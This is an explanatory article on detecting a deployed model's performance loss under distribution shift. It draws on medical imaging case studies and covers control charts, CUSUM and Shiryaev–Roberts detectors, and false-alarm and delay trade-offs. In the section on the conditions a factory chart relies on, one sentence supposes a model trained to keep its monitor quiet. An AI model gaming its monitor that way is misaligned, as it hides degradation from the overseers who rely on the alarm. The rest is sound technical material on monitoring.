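# Can a model reliably flag its own degradation under distribution shift?

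## What self-monitoring is and where its methods come from

In machine learning, self-monitoring means detecting a drop in a deployed model's performance, either by the model itself or by a procedure that tracks it. It is needed because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. A classifier given shifted data still returns an answer for every case, often with its usual confidence, so a drop in accuracy may go unnoticed. Most of the statistical methods for detecting such a drop derive from industrial quality control, where engineers have worked since the 1920s to distinguish real changes in a production process from its ordinary variation.

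In the winter of 2023–24, a team from Google and several British hospitals ran Google's mammography model alongside human readers at 12 breast cancer screening sites in London, with no effect on any woman's care. The model gives each set of mammograms a score, and women who score above a threshold are recalled for further tests. The team had set the threshold using mammograms from 2016. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that after about two weeks the model was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team wanted the model to stay within two percentage points of the human rate, but the gaps were 7.5 and 7.0 points. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1% of the women in the study, so the great majority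 of the extra recalls were errors.

A radiologist reading one case at a time would have had trouble noticing the problem, because a single case doesn't reveal the recall rate. The model also ranked cases as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, was still 0.98. Confirmed outcomes were years away, since the team's retrospective study had followed women for up to 39 months to determine who had cancer. The team caught the problem because it had planned an early check of the recall rate and had human readers to compare with. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

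Missed findings are harder to notice than excess recalls, which create work for someone. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two classifiers on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them with the same thresholds on radiographs from Stanford and Hanoi. One of the networks caught 42.4% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford radiographs for edema with an AUC of 0.83. A count of edema flags could not have shown whether anything was wrong, because sometimes there is no edema to flag. Radiologists found none in any of the 3,000 Hanoi radiographs.

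### Risk and the three kinds of shift

A label is the correct answer for a case, against which someone can score the model's output. The model's risk is its expected loss on a given distribution $P$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is the loss, the penalty for answering $f(x)$ when the correct answer is $y$. If the loss is 1 for every error and 0 for every correct answer, the risk is the error rate. A monitor is a procedure that uses a stream of signals from the deployed system to determine when to raise an alarm. Its baseline comes from reference data collected during a period of acceptable performance. Where labels are missing, the monitor has to use a proxy, a signal that stands in for the true error, as the recall rate did in London.

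A measured change in risk can reflect a change in how the data were labeled, because label quality varies. The NIH labels were mined automatically from radiology reports, while the Hanoi labels came from the consensus of five radiologists. Across the ten findings that can be compared, the network that missed the edema had an average AUC of 0.829 at NIH and 0.893 in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues consider the increase consistent with cleaner labels.

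The usual taxonomy of shifts follows from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, $p(x)$, while the relation between input and label, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. The standard medical example is a new imaging machine, which can change a clinic's inputs overnight. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial model with one threshold on 22,673 Swiss screening examinations from three manufacturers' machines. The model flagged 23.5% of the examinations from the Siemens machine and 5.0% of those from the Philips machine. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens machine and 65.7% on the Philips one, though the Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers and has a confidence interval of 48% to 81%. Giving the Philips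 machine its own threshold raised the share of cancers caught only to 77.1%.

Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, $p(y)$, while cases with a given label look the same as before. Dolin and colleagues give the example of seasonal flu. Label shift can change the error rate a lot even if the model treats sick and healthy people the same way as before. If a flu classifier catches 60% of flu cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it errs on $0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.99 \times 0.05$, or about 5.4%, of patients when 1% have flu, and on $0.20 \times 0.40 + 0.80 \times 0.05$, or 12%, when 20% do.

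Concept drift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$ while the inputs stay the same. A new medical guideline can bring it about: yesterday's image now deserves a different label. A monitor without labels is helpless against concept drift in this pure form. The model is a fixed function of its input, so if the inputs keep their distribution, the scores and every internal quantity keep theirs. (Writers on data streams often use "concept drift" more loosely, for any change in the joint distribution.)

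In practice, a shift is rarely of only one type. For the London drift, Kelly and colleagues list newer mammography machines, differences in the share of women with cancer, and human readers who had recalled fewer healthy women since 2016. The change in the readers affected the standard the team used to judge the model, not the model's inputs.

### Three arrangements under one name

Surveys tend to classify monitoring by what is being monitored. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry writing, separates monitoring the data from monitoring the model's behavior. Who does the checking, and on what evidence, matters at least as much for deciding whether to trust an alarm.

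In the most literal form of self-monitoring, someone asks a language model whether its answer is reliable, or whether its work has been getting worse, and reads the reply. The model can draw on the current input, what training left in its weights, and anything the operator gives it. It has no labels. Unless someone supplies a record of past cases, it also cannot compare this week with last month, and it cannot detect a doubled recall rate from a single case. An image classifier cannot report on itself this way because its output has no place for such a report.

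A separate test can instead check whether the model's confidence or its internal features, the numbers that a network computes between input and output, have moved away from the reference data. It needs no labels and covers every case. The London recall check was a simple test of this sort, since a recall rate comes from the model's outputs alone. Such a test measures a signal rather than the errors themselves, and results so far are mixed on how well the signal tracks the errors. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) used four measures of distance to compare a tumor classifier's inputs at two outside sites with those at its home site, then checked the results against the drop in AUC over 20 batches. It cautiously concludes that a shift in the inputs can give early warning of "potential performance variation".

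Chapagai and colleagues' results show why this care is needed. They used the distance between the model's score and its threshold as a measure of confidence, and measured how often a correct flag had a larger distance than a wrong one. This happened 61% to 69% of the time across models and hospitals, compared with 50% by chance. They also tried saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that influenced a decision. The maps changed between hospitals, but the direction of the change depended on the finding and the network, so a change alone did not show that decisions had become less reliable. For one network, the relation between the maps and correctness reversed between NIH and Hanoi, and an error detector tuned at NIH performed worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them. These results concern single cases. A monitor can reduce noise by averaging over thousands of cases,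 but averaging does not correct a signal whose meaning has changed.

Only an outside process that checks outputs against labels measures the risk directly, and it does so under any kind of shift. But getting the labels takes time and labor. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls performance monitoring impractical in fields where labels take long to arrive. Averages can also hide a failing subgroup, and checking small subgroups takes a lot of data. Kelly and colleagues did not get enough cases from two months at two London services for a conclusive analysis of fairness.

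### From control charts to drift detectors

Walter Shewhart, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, sketched the modern control chart in a memorandum of May 16, 1924. The chart plots a measurement over time between two limits, and engineers look for a cause when a point falls outside them. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, illustrated the idea with handwriting. When a person writes the letter *a* repeatedly, no two are alike, but they vary within a range that distinguishes them from another person's. He called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary.

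The handbook chapter *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the practice that grew out of this. In Phase I, engineers compute limits from historical data, investigate the points that fall outside them, discard some of those points and recompute the limits. In Phase II, they compare live measurements with the final limits. A model's reference data serve the same purpose as the historical data in Phase I.

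The handbook also warns that "in control" means only predictable. On NIH's own test radiographs, about 64% of the flags from the network that missed edema at Stanford were wrong, though noisy labels probably account for some of that. A chart of this rate could stay inside its limits for years. "Out of control" means that the current data no longer seem to come from the same population as the baseline, whether or not the change does harm. Dolin and colleagues therefore test separately for a change in the data and for a loss of performance beyond a chosen tolerance.

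Shewhart's basic chart tests each point separately. Sequential analysis, which adds up evidence as it arrives, was developed during the Second World War. The US Navy was comparing two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and statisticians at Columbia University wanted to know whether a trial could stop early once the answer was clear, while still controlling its error rates. Abraham Wald's solution, described in his *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), was to decide after each observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or take another observation. Thousands of wartime production facilities used the method, according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*.

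Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but a production line needs continued monitoring because it may start to go wrong at any time. In 1954, E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge adapted the running sum to this situation. His CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart accumulates evidence of a change, keeps the sum from falling below zero so that a long good spell cannot mask a later fault, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Page judged a scheme by the average number of articles inspected before it called for action, which should be large while quality holds and small once it has fallen.

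Half a century later, researchers on data streams, where a classifier handles an endless sequence of cases, began to chart the classifier's mistakes. In 2004, João Gama and colleagues published the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which is close to a Shewhart chart of the error rate. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) explains that DDM tracks the error rate $p_t$ over the first $i$ cases and its standard deviation $s_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)/i}$, and keeps their values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the best point so far. DDM warns when $p_t + s_t$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and signals drift when it reaches $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$.

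Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of its first 1,000 cases and its error rate then doubles. DDM's drift threshold is about 0.128, and if the errors arrive evenly, DDM crosses it after roughly 240 more cases. That might take an afternoon if labels arrive immediately, but in breast screening, the final labels for 240 women could take three years.

DDM was the first detector to define separate warning and drift levels, according to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), and many successors kept its basic design but changed the statistic. EDDM counts the cases between one error and the next, which helps detect gradual drift. ADWIN compares the averages of two windows of data. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of detectors that track performance, classifies DDM and its relatives as statistical process control methods.

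### The conditions a factory chart relies on

The textbook error rates for control charts depend on conditions that a telephone plant could more or less arrange. How well these old methods work for a learned system depends on which of those conditions it meets.

- The quality is measurable. An inspector can put a gauge on a part and read the property that matters. In London the property that mattered was a correct recall decision, and the team had to make do with the recall rate. Internal features raise a further difficulty. Classical charts work on simple summaries such as a mean, and *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) points out how hard it is to choose a summary for high-dimensional representations. One of the chest networks computes 1,024 pooled features per radiograph.
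- The baseline is stable. Phase I assumes a period in which the process behaved as it normally does and will go on doing. The London threshold rested on data seven years old, and even within the two months of the trial the mix of women varied markedly from week to week.
- The readings are independent. Charts work best with independent, normally distributed observations, according to Minitab's *Assistant Variables Control Charts*, the guidance of a statistics software company. Patients come in clusters that share a flu wave or a scanner, so a hundred cases may carry the evidence of far fewer.
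- The process is indifferent to the chart. Engineers act on an alarm, but the metal does not behave differently because someone plots its diameter. When the London team acted on its recall figures it moved the threshold, which changed the very rate it was watching, and it had to begin a new period of monitoring. A model whose training rewarded it for keeping the monitor quiet would break this condition far more seriously.

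## Deciding what an alarm should mean

A monitor that alarms at any change in the data will often lead people to fix a model that works. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey. Cao trained a model on Californian data to classify people by income and then tested it elsewhere. The average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota are about equally far from California's. The model's error rate was 17.1% in California, but it fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A monitor that compared input averages and alarmed for South Dakota would also have alarmed for DC, where the model made fewer errors than in California.

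A shift matters if it is harmful, meaning that it raises the risk by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. Any other shift is benign. Neither the statistical distance nor how different the data look to a person is a good guide to whether a shift is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it corrupted ones. Moving the digit within the frame was the only corruption that consistently pushed the error past their tolerance, though it arguably looks milder than the others, which included blurring the image and drawing a zigzag across it.

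Giving a general change test access to the model's errors does not solve the problem either. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this with conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence against the assumption that all the data come from one distribution. They used a score that fell when the model did badly on labeled cases. In their simulations, the martingales behaved much the same under slow benign drift as under slow harmful drift. When the data had shifted before monitoring began, the martingales did not react, because the distribution did not change afterward.

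### Stating the hypotheses

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the risk itself. They call the distribution behind the reference data the source and the one the model meets in use the target. With $R_S(f)$ and $R_T(f)$ for the model's risk on each, and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: R_T(f) > R_S(f) + \varepsilon$$

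The null hypothesis $H_0$ covers unchanged data, every benign shift and every improvement. An alarm is a claim that $H_0$ is false, so an alarm for DC would be a false alarm even though the data changed.

If the target distribution keeps drifting, there is no single $R_T$ to test. In that case, Podkopaev and Ramdas use the running risk, which is the average risk over all cases since monitoring began. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps that definition. Under it, a long good record can delay an alarm. Suppose a model errs on 10% of its first 10,000 cases and on 20% from then on, with a tolerance of five points. The running risk passes 15% only after another 10,000 cases, and until then even a perfect test of whether it exceeds that limit should not raise an alarm. Cao's null hypothesis avoids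 this delay by limiting the expected loss in every round, whatever happened before. For a model that will run for years, that seems closer to what its operator wants to know.

### Choosing the loss and the limit

The error rate of the flu classifier from the previous section rises from about 5.4% to 12% when flu becomes common. If the clinic defines risk as the error rate and tolerates a rise of five points, a bad flu season is a harmful shift. If it instead defines risk as the share of flu patients the model misses, the risk stays at 40% and the season is benign. Both answers are correct. The first suits a clinic that has to deal with every wrong result, and the second suits one that wants to know whether the model has become worse at recognizing flu.

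Podkopaev and Ramdas list several other losses. One weights errors by class, so that a missed cancer can count more than a needless recall. The Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, also penalizes confident mistakes. For a model that answers with a set of candidate labels, the loss can be 1 whenever the set leaves out the correct one. They tested such a model on photographs with three levels of added fog, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful at a tolerance of five points. Their method requires a loss with an upper bound. With an unbounded loss, such as log loss, a single rare case can outweigh any number of ordinary ones, and no finite sample can limit the true risk without further assumptions.

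The limit can be absolute, as in $H_0$ above, or relative, with $R_T(f) \le (1+\varepsilon)R_S(f)$ as the null hypothesis. The difference is largest for models that rarely err. If a model has a 1% error rate, an absolute tolerance of five points lets it rise to 6%, while a relative tolerance of 50% lets it rise only to 1.5%. A relative limit is usually more sensible when errors are rare and serious, but confirming such a small rise takes many labels.

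A third option is a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the source, such as an alarm once accuracy drops below 80%. Cao uses one, which for the income model is an error rate of 20.1%. DC's error rate is below that limit and South Dakota's is above it. The other two options rely on an estimate of the source risk, so the monitor has to allow for error in that baseline. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, this allowance was about 2.5 points with 1,000 labeled source cases. With a tolerance of five points, the monitor could then respond only once the risk was about 7.5 points above the measured baseline.

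A natural way to choose the tolerance is to consider the action that follows an alarm. If an alarm means withdrawing the model for a month, the tolerance should be about the rise in risk at which a month without the model starts to do less harm than a month with it. The London screening team's tolerance of two percentage points was of this kind, although it applied to a proxy.

### Three promises about false alarms

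Let $T$ be the time of the first alarm. The traditional guarantee is a long average run length, which is the mean of $T$ when nothing has changed. If the chart restarts after each alarm, this is also the average time between false alarms, as *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) points out. The field settled on a mean rather than a probability because, as *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) explains, the probability of an alarm before the change depends on when the change comes, and is close to one under almost any rule if the change comes late enough.

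A mean can mislead, however. Imagine a monitor that tosses a coin when it starts. On heads it alarms at once, and on tails it never alarms. Its average run length is infinite, the best possible value, yet half of all deployments begin with a false alarm and the other half have no monitoring. Cao describes a less obvious case, a rule that does detect changes. With probability 99%, say, it alarms on the first case, and otherwise it runs a proper detector with its threshold raised a hundredfold. The rare long runs make up for all the short ones, and the average still meets its target. (Cao needs the example because a lower bound he proves on detection delay under a label budget fails if the average run length is the only constraint.)

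Nobody would use either rule in practice, and the average run length is more informative for ordinary charts. According to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, the run length of standard detection schemes is close to exponential when its average is long, and the mean fully determines an exponential distribution. A chart with an average run length of 1,000 days would therefore have about a 3% chance of a false alarm in its first 30 days and about a 31% chance in its first year. However, *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) warns that the average may not capture the whole risk of a false alarm.

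A bigger problem for model monitoring is that the textbook average run length assumes the data's distribution never changes, so it doesn't measure how often benign shifts will set off alarms. A chart of the inputs could have an average run length of 1,000 days and still alarm the day after the model is deployed in DC.

The second promise is a small probability of ever raising a false alarm:

$$P_{H_0}(T < \infty) \le \delta$$

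Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which relies on confidence sequences, gives this guarantee under every benign shift, and Zhang and colleagues offer the same one. The guarantee is easy to explain to a hospital board, but it has a drawback, which Tartakovsky describes for classical change detection in *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*. To keep the chance of a false alarm below $\delta$ forever, the usual charts need a threshold that rises with time. A change in the tenth year therefore takes longer to detect than the same change in the first, and the delay grows without limit, with the logarithm of the time of the change. Conversely, any chart with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm.

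The second promise can be converted into the first. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a scheme that starts a new test at every time step and alarms when any of them does. This also deals with the problem of a long good record diluting the running risk. The guarantee becomes an average run length of at least $1/\delta$, which is much weaker than it may look, since a $\delta$ of 1% gives only 100 steps.

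The third promise limits the probability of a false alarm within a finite window. Cao's version is

$$P(T \le m) \le \frac{m}{A} \qquad \text{for every } m \ge 1$$

for every process whose risk stays within the limit, where the operator chooses $A$. With $A$ at one million and 1,000 labeled cases a day, the chance of a false alarm is at most 3% in the first 30 days and at most 36.5% in the first year. These figures are close to the exponential ones above, but they are guarantees and they cover benign shifts. The coin-tossing monitor fails immediately, because the bound allows it only a one-in-a-million chance of an alarm on the first case. Cao's windows all begin at the start of monitoring. The statistician Tze Leung Lai proposed a bound in 1998 for windows of a given length that begin at any time, according to Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*.

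For most deployed models the third promise looks like the right one, because their owners will replace them within a few years and don't need a permanent guarantee. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, likewise argue that real monitoring has a finite horizon. An operator who knows the horizon can choose a constant threshold to suit it. If the horizon is unknown, the false-alarm probability of a CUSUM chart with a constant threshold approaches one over time, so Huang and Veeravalli raise the threshold with the logarithm of time.

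### Detection delay and how much of it to allow

A monitor can satisfy any of these promises by never raising an alarm, so it also needs a limit on its detection delay, the time between the start of a harmful shift and the alarm. If the shift starts at time $\nu$ and the alarm comes at time $T$, the average delay is the mean of $T - \nu$ over the runs with no alarm before $\nu$. This average can depend on $\nu$, and Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that no single rule with a given average run length minimizes it for every $\nu$.

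Gary Lorden of Caltech responded in 1971 by judging a rule on its worst case. Much of his early work on detecting changes came out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. Lorden's criterion takes the worst change time and also the worst possible data before the change:

$$\sup_{\nu \ge 1}\ \sup_{X_1,\dots,X_{\nu-1}} \mathbb{E}_\nu\left[(T-\nu+1)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_{\nu-1}\right]$$

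Here $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ is the expectation when the change happens at $\nu$, the superscript plus replaces negative values with zero, and the extra 1 counts the first changed observation. Moshe Pollak's later criterion still uses the worst change time but averages over the data before the change. The worst-case delay can be much longer than the average. Cao gives the example of a monitor that gets one label every 100 cases. It waits 49.5 cases on average for the next label if the shift comes at a random moment, but 99 if the shift comes just after a label. Lorden's figure is safer when nobody can predict when a shift will come, or when someone might choose its timing.

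Even Lorden's criterion measures an expected delay, so a detector can do well on it and still occasionally raise an alarm very late. Huang and Veeravalli instead use latency, the shortest time within which the alarm comes with a chosen high probability, whenever the change happens. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, set a deadline after the change, count any later alarm as a miss and maximize the probability of meeting the deadline. If the alarm has to come on the first changed observation, the best rule is a Shewhart chart, which looks at each observation separately. With a longer deadline, the best rule combines the evidence from recent observations.

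The deadline itself has to come from the harm that a shift does while nobody knows about it. If the model handles $n$ cases per unit of time, the shift adds $\Delta$ to the error rate, each extra error costs $k$, and the operator can accept a total loss of $H$, then the delay budget is

$$d = \frac{H}{n\,\Delta\,k}$$

Suppose a lender grants 2,000 loans a month, and a shift raises the default rate from 3% to 5%. That adds 40 defaults a month at $5,000 each, or $200,000 a month. If the lender can bear a loss of $1 million, it has five months to detect the shift. If defaults come to light three months after the loan, the lender will by then know the outcomes of only the first two months of affected loans. But those 4,000 loans will include about 200 defaults instead of the usual 120, which is enough to see the change clearly.

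The same reasoning gives a driverless car only seconds. Suppose sudden fog makes its vision system miss something dangerous once every ten minutes on average, and the operator accepts a 1% chance of such a miss before the car slows down. The car then has 1% of 600 seconds, or six seconds, to slow down. If slowing down takes four seconds, the monitor has two seconds to raise an alarm, or 20 frames at ten frames a second. No labels will arrive in that time, so the monitor has to rely on a proxy. The lender can reasonably plan around the average delay because its losses build up steadily. For the car, the probability of missing the deadline matters more, because an alarm after a collision is useless.

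The false-alarm guarantee also needs converting into clock time. In a car that processes ten frames a second, an average run length of one million frames means a false alarm after just under 28 hours of driving, on average. A fleet of 1,000 such cars on the road would have one about every 100 seconds.

Delay and false alarms can also be put on one scale, as Albert Shiryaev did in the 1960s. In the version that Tartakovsky and colleagues describe, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each observation after the change as a loss of $c$. The shift costs the lender $100 for each loan granted, so if a needless review of the scoring model costs $100,000, $c$ is 0.001 per loan. Waiting for 1,000 more loans, about two weeks' business, then costs as much as one false alarm. Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm once the probability that a change has already happened passes a threshold. Computing that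 probability requires an assumption about how often changes occur.

Both the budget and $c$ depend on the size of the shift. If the default rate rose by only one point, the lender would lose $100,000 a month and could wait ten months. A monitor can therefore take longer to detect small shifts, which helps because they are also the hardest to detect.

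## Classical control charts and the delay they imply

An operator who has a label for every case can estimate the detection delay before monitoring begins. The estimate needs only the error rates before and after the shift and the average run length the operator wants. For example, a classifier might err on 10% of cases, and its operator might want an alarm if the rate rises to 20%. We assume for now that the cases are independent and that labels arrive immediately.

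### Three charts on one stream of answers

The three classical charts all score a case by its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed outcome if the change has happened, divided by its probability if it hasn't. A wrong answer is twice as likely at 20% error as at 10%, so its ratio is 2. A correct answer has a ratio of 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. Taking natural logarithms turns the ratios into scores that can be added:

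$$\ell(X) = \log \frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}$$

Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions of a single observation before and after the change. A wrong answer scores +0.69 and a correct one −0.12, so about six correct answers cancel one error.

A Shewhart chart tests each observation separately, so with single answers it alarms either at every error or never. The operator therefore has to group the cases into batches. With batches of 100 and an alarm at 18 or more errors, about 1% of batches alarm at a 10% error rate, which gives an average run length of about 10,000 cases. At a 20% error rate, 73% of batches alarm, so detection takes about 137 cases on average if the change comes at the start of a batch. Batches of 20 with an alarm at seven or more errors give more frequent false alarms, about one every 8,400 cases, and a longer delay of about 230 cases. The drawback of large batches is that the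 operator has to wait for all 100 cases even if the error rate jumps to 30%.

Because a Shewhart chart has no memory, it can miss a small, lasting change completely. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares a CUSUM chart with a Shewhart chart on escalator maintenance records in which the times between faults and the repair times had become shorter. By the 16th observation, the CUSUM statistic was high enough for an alarm even with the threshold set for an average run length of about 3,000. The Shewhart chart never alarmed, even with its threshold set for an average run length of 50.

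Page's CUSUM adds up the scores and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\ S_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

It alarms when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. The Shiryaev–Roberts chart works with the ratios themselves:

$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts chart alarms when $R_n$ reaches a threshold $A$. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this chart and the CUSUM treat the unknown time of the change differently. The CUSUM uses the starting point that makes a change look most likely, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points. The 1 in the Shiryaev–Roberts formula stands for the possibility that the change begins with the current case.

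This is how both statistics develop over 12 answers:

| Case | Answer | Score | CUSUM $S_n$ | Shiryaev–Roberts $R_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | −0.12 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | wrong | +0.69 | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| 3 | correct | −0.12 | 0.58 | 4.2 |
| 4 | correct | −0.12 | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| 5 | correct | −0.12 | 0.34 | 5.0 |
| 6 | wrong | +0.69 | 1.03 | 12.1 |
| 7 | wrong | +0.69 | 1.73 | 26.1 |
| 8 | correct | −0.12 | 1.61 | 24.1 |
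| 9 | wrong | +0.69 | 2.30 | 50.2 |
| 10 | correct | −0.12 | 2.18 | 45.6 |
| 11 | wrong | +0.69 | 2.88 | 93.1 |
| 12 | wrong | +0.69 | 3.57 | 188.2 |

The first answer would have lowered the CUSUM to −0.12, so the reset holds it at zero. With a threshold of 3, the CUSUM raises an alarm at case 12. That threshold is too low for most uses because it gives a false alarm about every 600 cases when the error rate is 10%.

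Because the CUSUM resets, it takes no longer to detect a change after 10,000 good cases than after 1,000. DDM averages over its whole record, so its delay in the earlier example would grow from about 240 cases to about 640.

Writers on concept drift usually call the CUSUM the Page–Hinkley test. The version for binary outcomes is the Bernoulli CUSUM. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), its first major field application was in surgery, where it tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had moved from an acceptable baseline. Monitoring a classifier's error rate on labeled cases is much the same problem.

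### Why the delay grows with a logarithm

Lorden's 1971 analysis, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky set out step by step, starts from a simpler test that adds up the scores from a fixed starting case, without any reset, and raises an alarm if the sum ever reaches $h$. If nothing has changed, the probability of an alarm is at most $e^{-h}$. Starting a new test of this kind at every case, as in the restarting scheme from the previous section, gives exactly the CUSUM. By the conversion given in that section, which Lorden proved, the CUSUM's average run length is at least $e^{h}$. Setting $h = \log\gamma$ therefore guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$.

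After the change, the sum rises by a certain average amount per case. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$:

$$D(f_1\,\|\,f_0) = \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\left[\log\frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right]$$

In words, the divergence is the average evidence for the change that one case supplies once the change has happened. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. The sum has to climb to $\log\gamma$ at $D$ per case, so

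$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log\gamma}{D(f_1\,\|\,f_0)}$$

Lorden also proved that as $\gamma$ grows, the ratio between the CUSUM's worst-case delay and the smallest possible for any rule with the same average run length approaches 1. Fifteen years later, George Moustakides showed that the CUSUM has exactly the smallest delay under Lorden's criterion for every average run length, provided the threshold gives precisely that run length. Xie and colleagues note that the worst case for a CUSUM is a change that begins while the sum is at zero.

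Moshe Pollak's 1985 result uses his own criterion, which averages the delay over the data before the change. He gave the Shiryaev–Roberts chart a random starting value instead of zero, so that the expected delay is the same whenever the change comes. The gap between this delay and the smallest possible one shrinks to zero as the average run length grows. The threshold $A$ is easy to choose for the basic chart, which starts at zero. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio averages 1, so $R_n$ rises by 1 per case on average, and its average value at the alarm equals the average run length. Since the alarm sounds only when $R_n$ reaches $A$, setting $A = 10{,}000$ guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000.

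The exact optimum under Pollak's criterion was unknown in general until *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (Tajer, 2026) characterized it for every average run length. Rules that come arbitrarily close to it resemble the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, but the amount they add at each step and their threshold can both vary over time. In one model with binary outcomes, the best rule performs strictly better than every Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a constant threshold, whatever its starting value.

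For a model monitor, the choice between these charts probably matters little. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that the CUSUM has a shorter expected delay for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones, but both follow the logarithmic rule to first order. All the theorems above assume that the observations are independent, that they follow $f_0$ before a single moment and $f_1$ from then on, and that the operator knows both distributions.

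### The numbers for a 10% baseline

For right and wrong answers, with error rates $p_0$ before and $p_1$ after the change, the divergence is

$$D = p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

A rise in error rate from 10% to 20% gives a divergence of $0.2 \times 0.693 - 0.8 \times 0.118$, or 0.0444 per case. For an average run length $\gamma$ of 10,000 labeled cases, $\log\gamma$ is 9.21, so the delay is about $9.21 / 0.0444$, or 210 cases. The delay is about 750 cases for a rise to 15% (divergence 0.0122) and about 60 cases for a rise to 30% (divergence 0.154).

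For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the rise, so halving the rise makes the delay almost four times as long. Making false alarms much rarer adds comparatively little delay. Raising the average run length a hundredfold, to a million cases, lengthens the delay for a rise to 20% from about 210 to about 310 cases.

These approximate figures are too high at this run length. A threshold of 9.21 is safe but higher than necessary. In the 10%-against-20% chart, it gives an average run length of about 350,000, and a threshold of about 5.7 is enough for 10,000. The table compares the logarithmic rule with a closer calculation that allows for chance fluctuations and for how far the last score carries the sum past the threshold. The last two columns are for CUSUM charts whose thresholds give an average run length of 10,000.

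| Error rate after the shift | Logarithmic rule | Chart tuned to that rate | Chart tuned to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4,400 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| 15% | 750 | 310 | 360 |
| 20% | 210 | 110 | 110 |
| 30% | 60 | 39 | 44 |

The logarithmic rule is accurate enough to identify a hopeless plan. A clinic that gets 50 confirmed outcomes a year will not detect a rise from 10% to 15% in time to act, whether detection takes 310 cases or 750. To choose the threshold, the operator should calculate or simulate the chart's run length.

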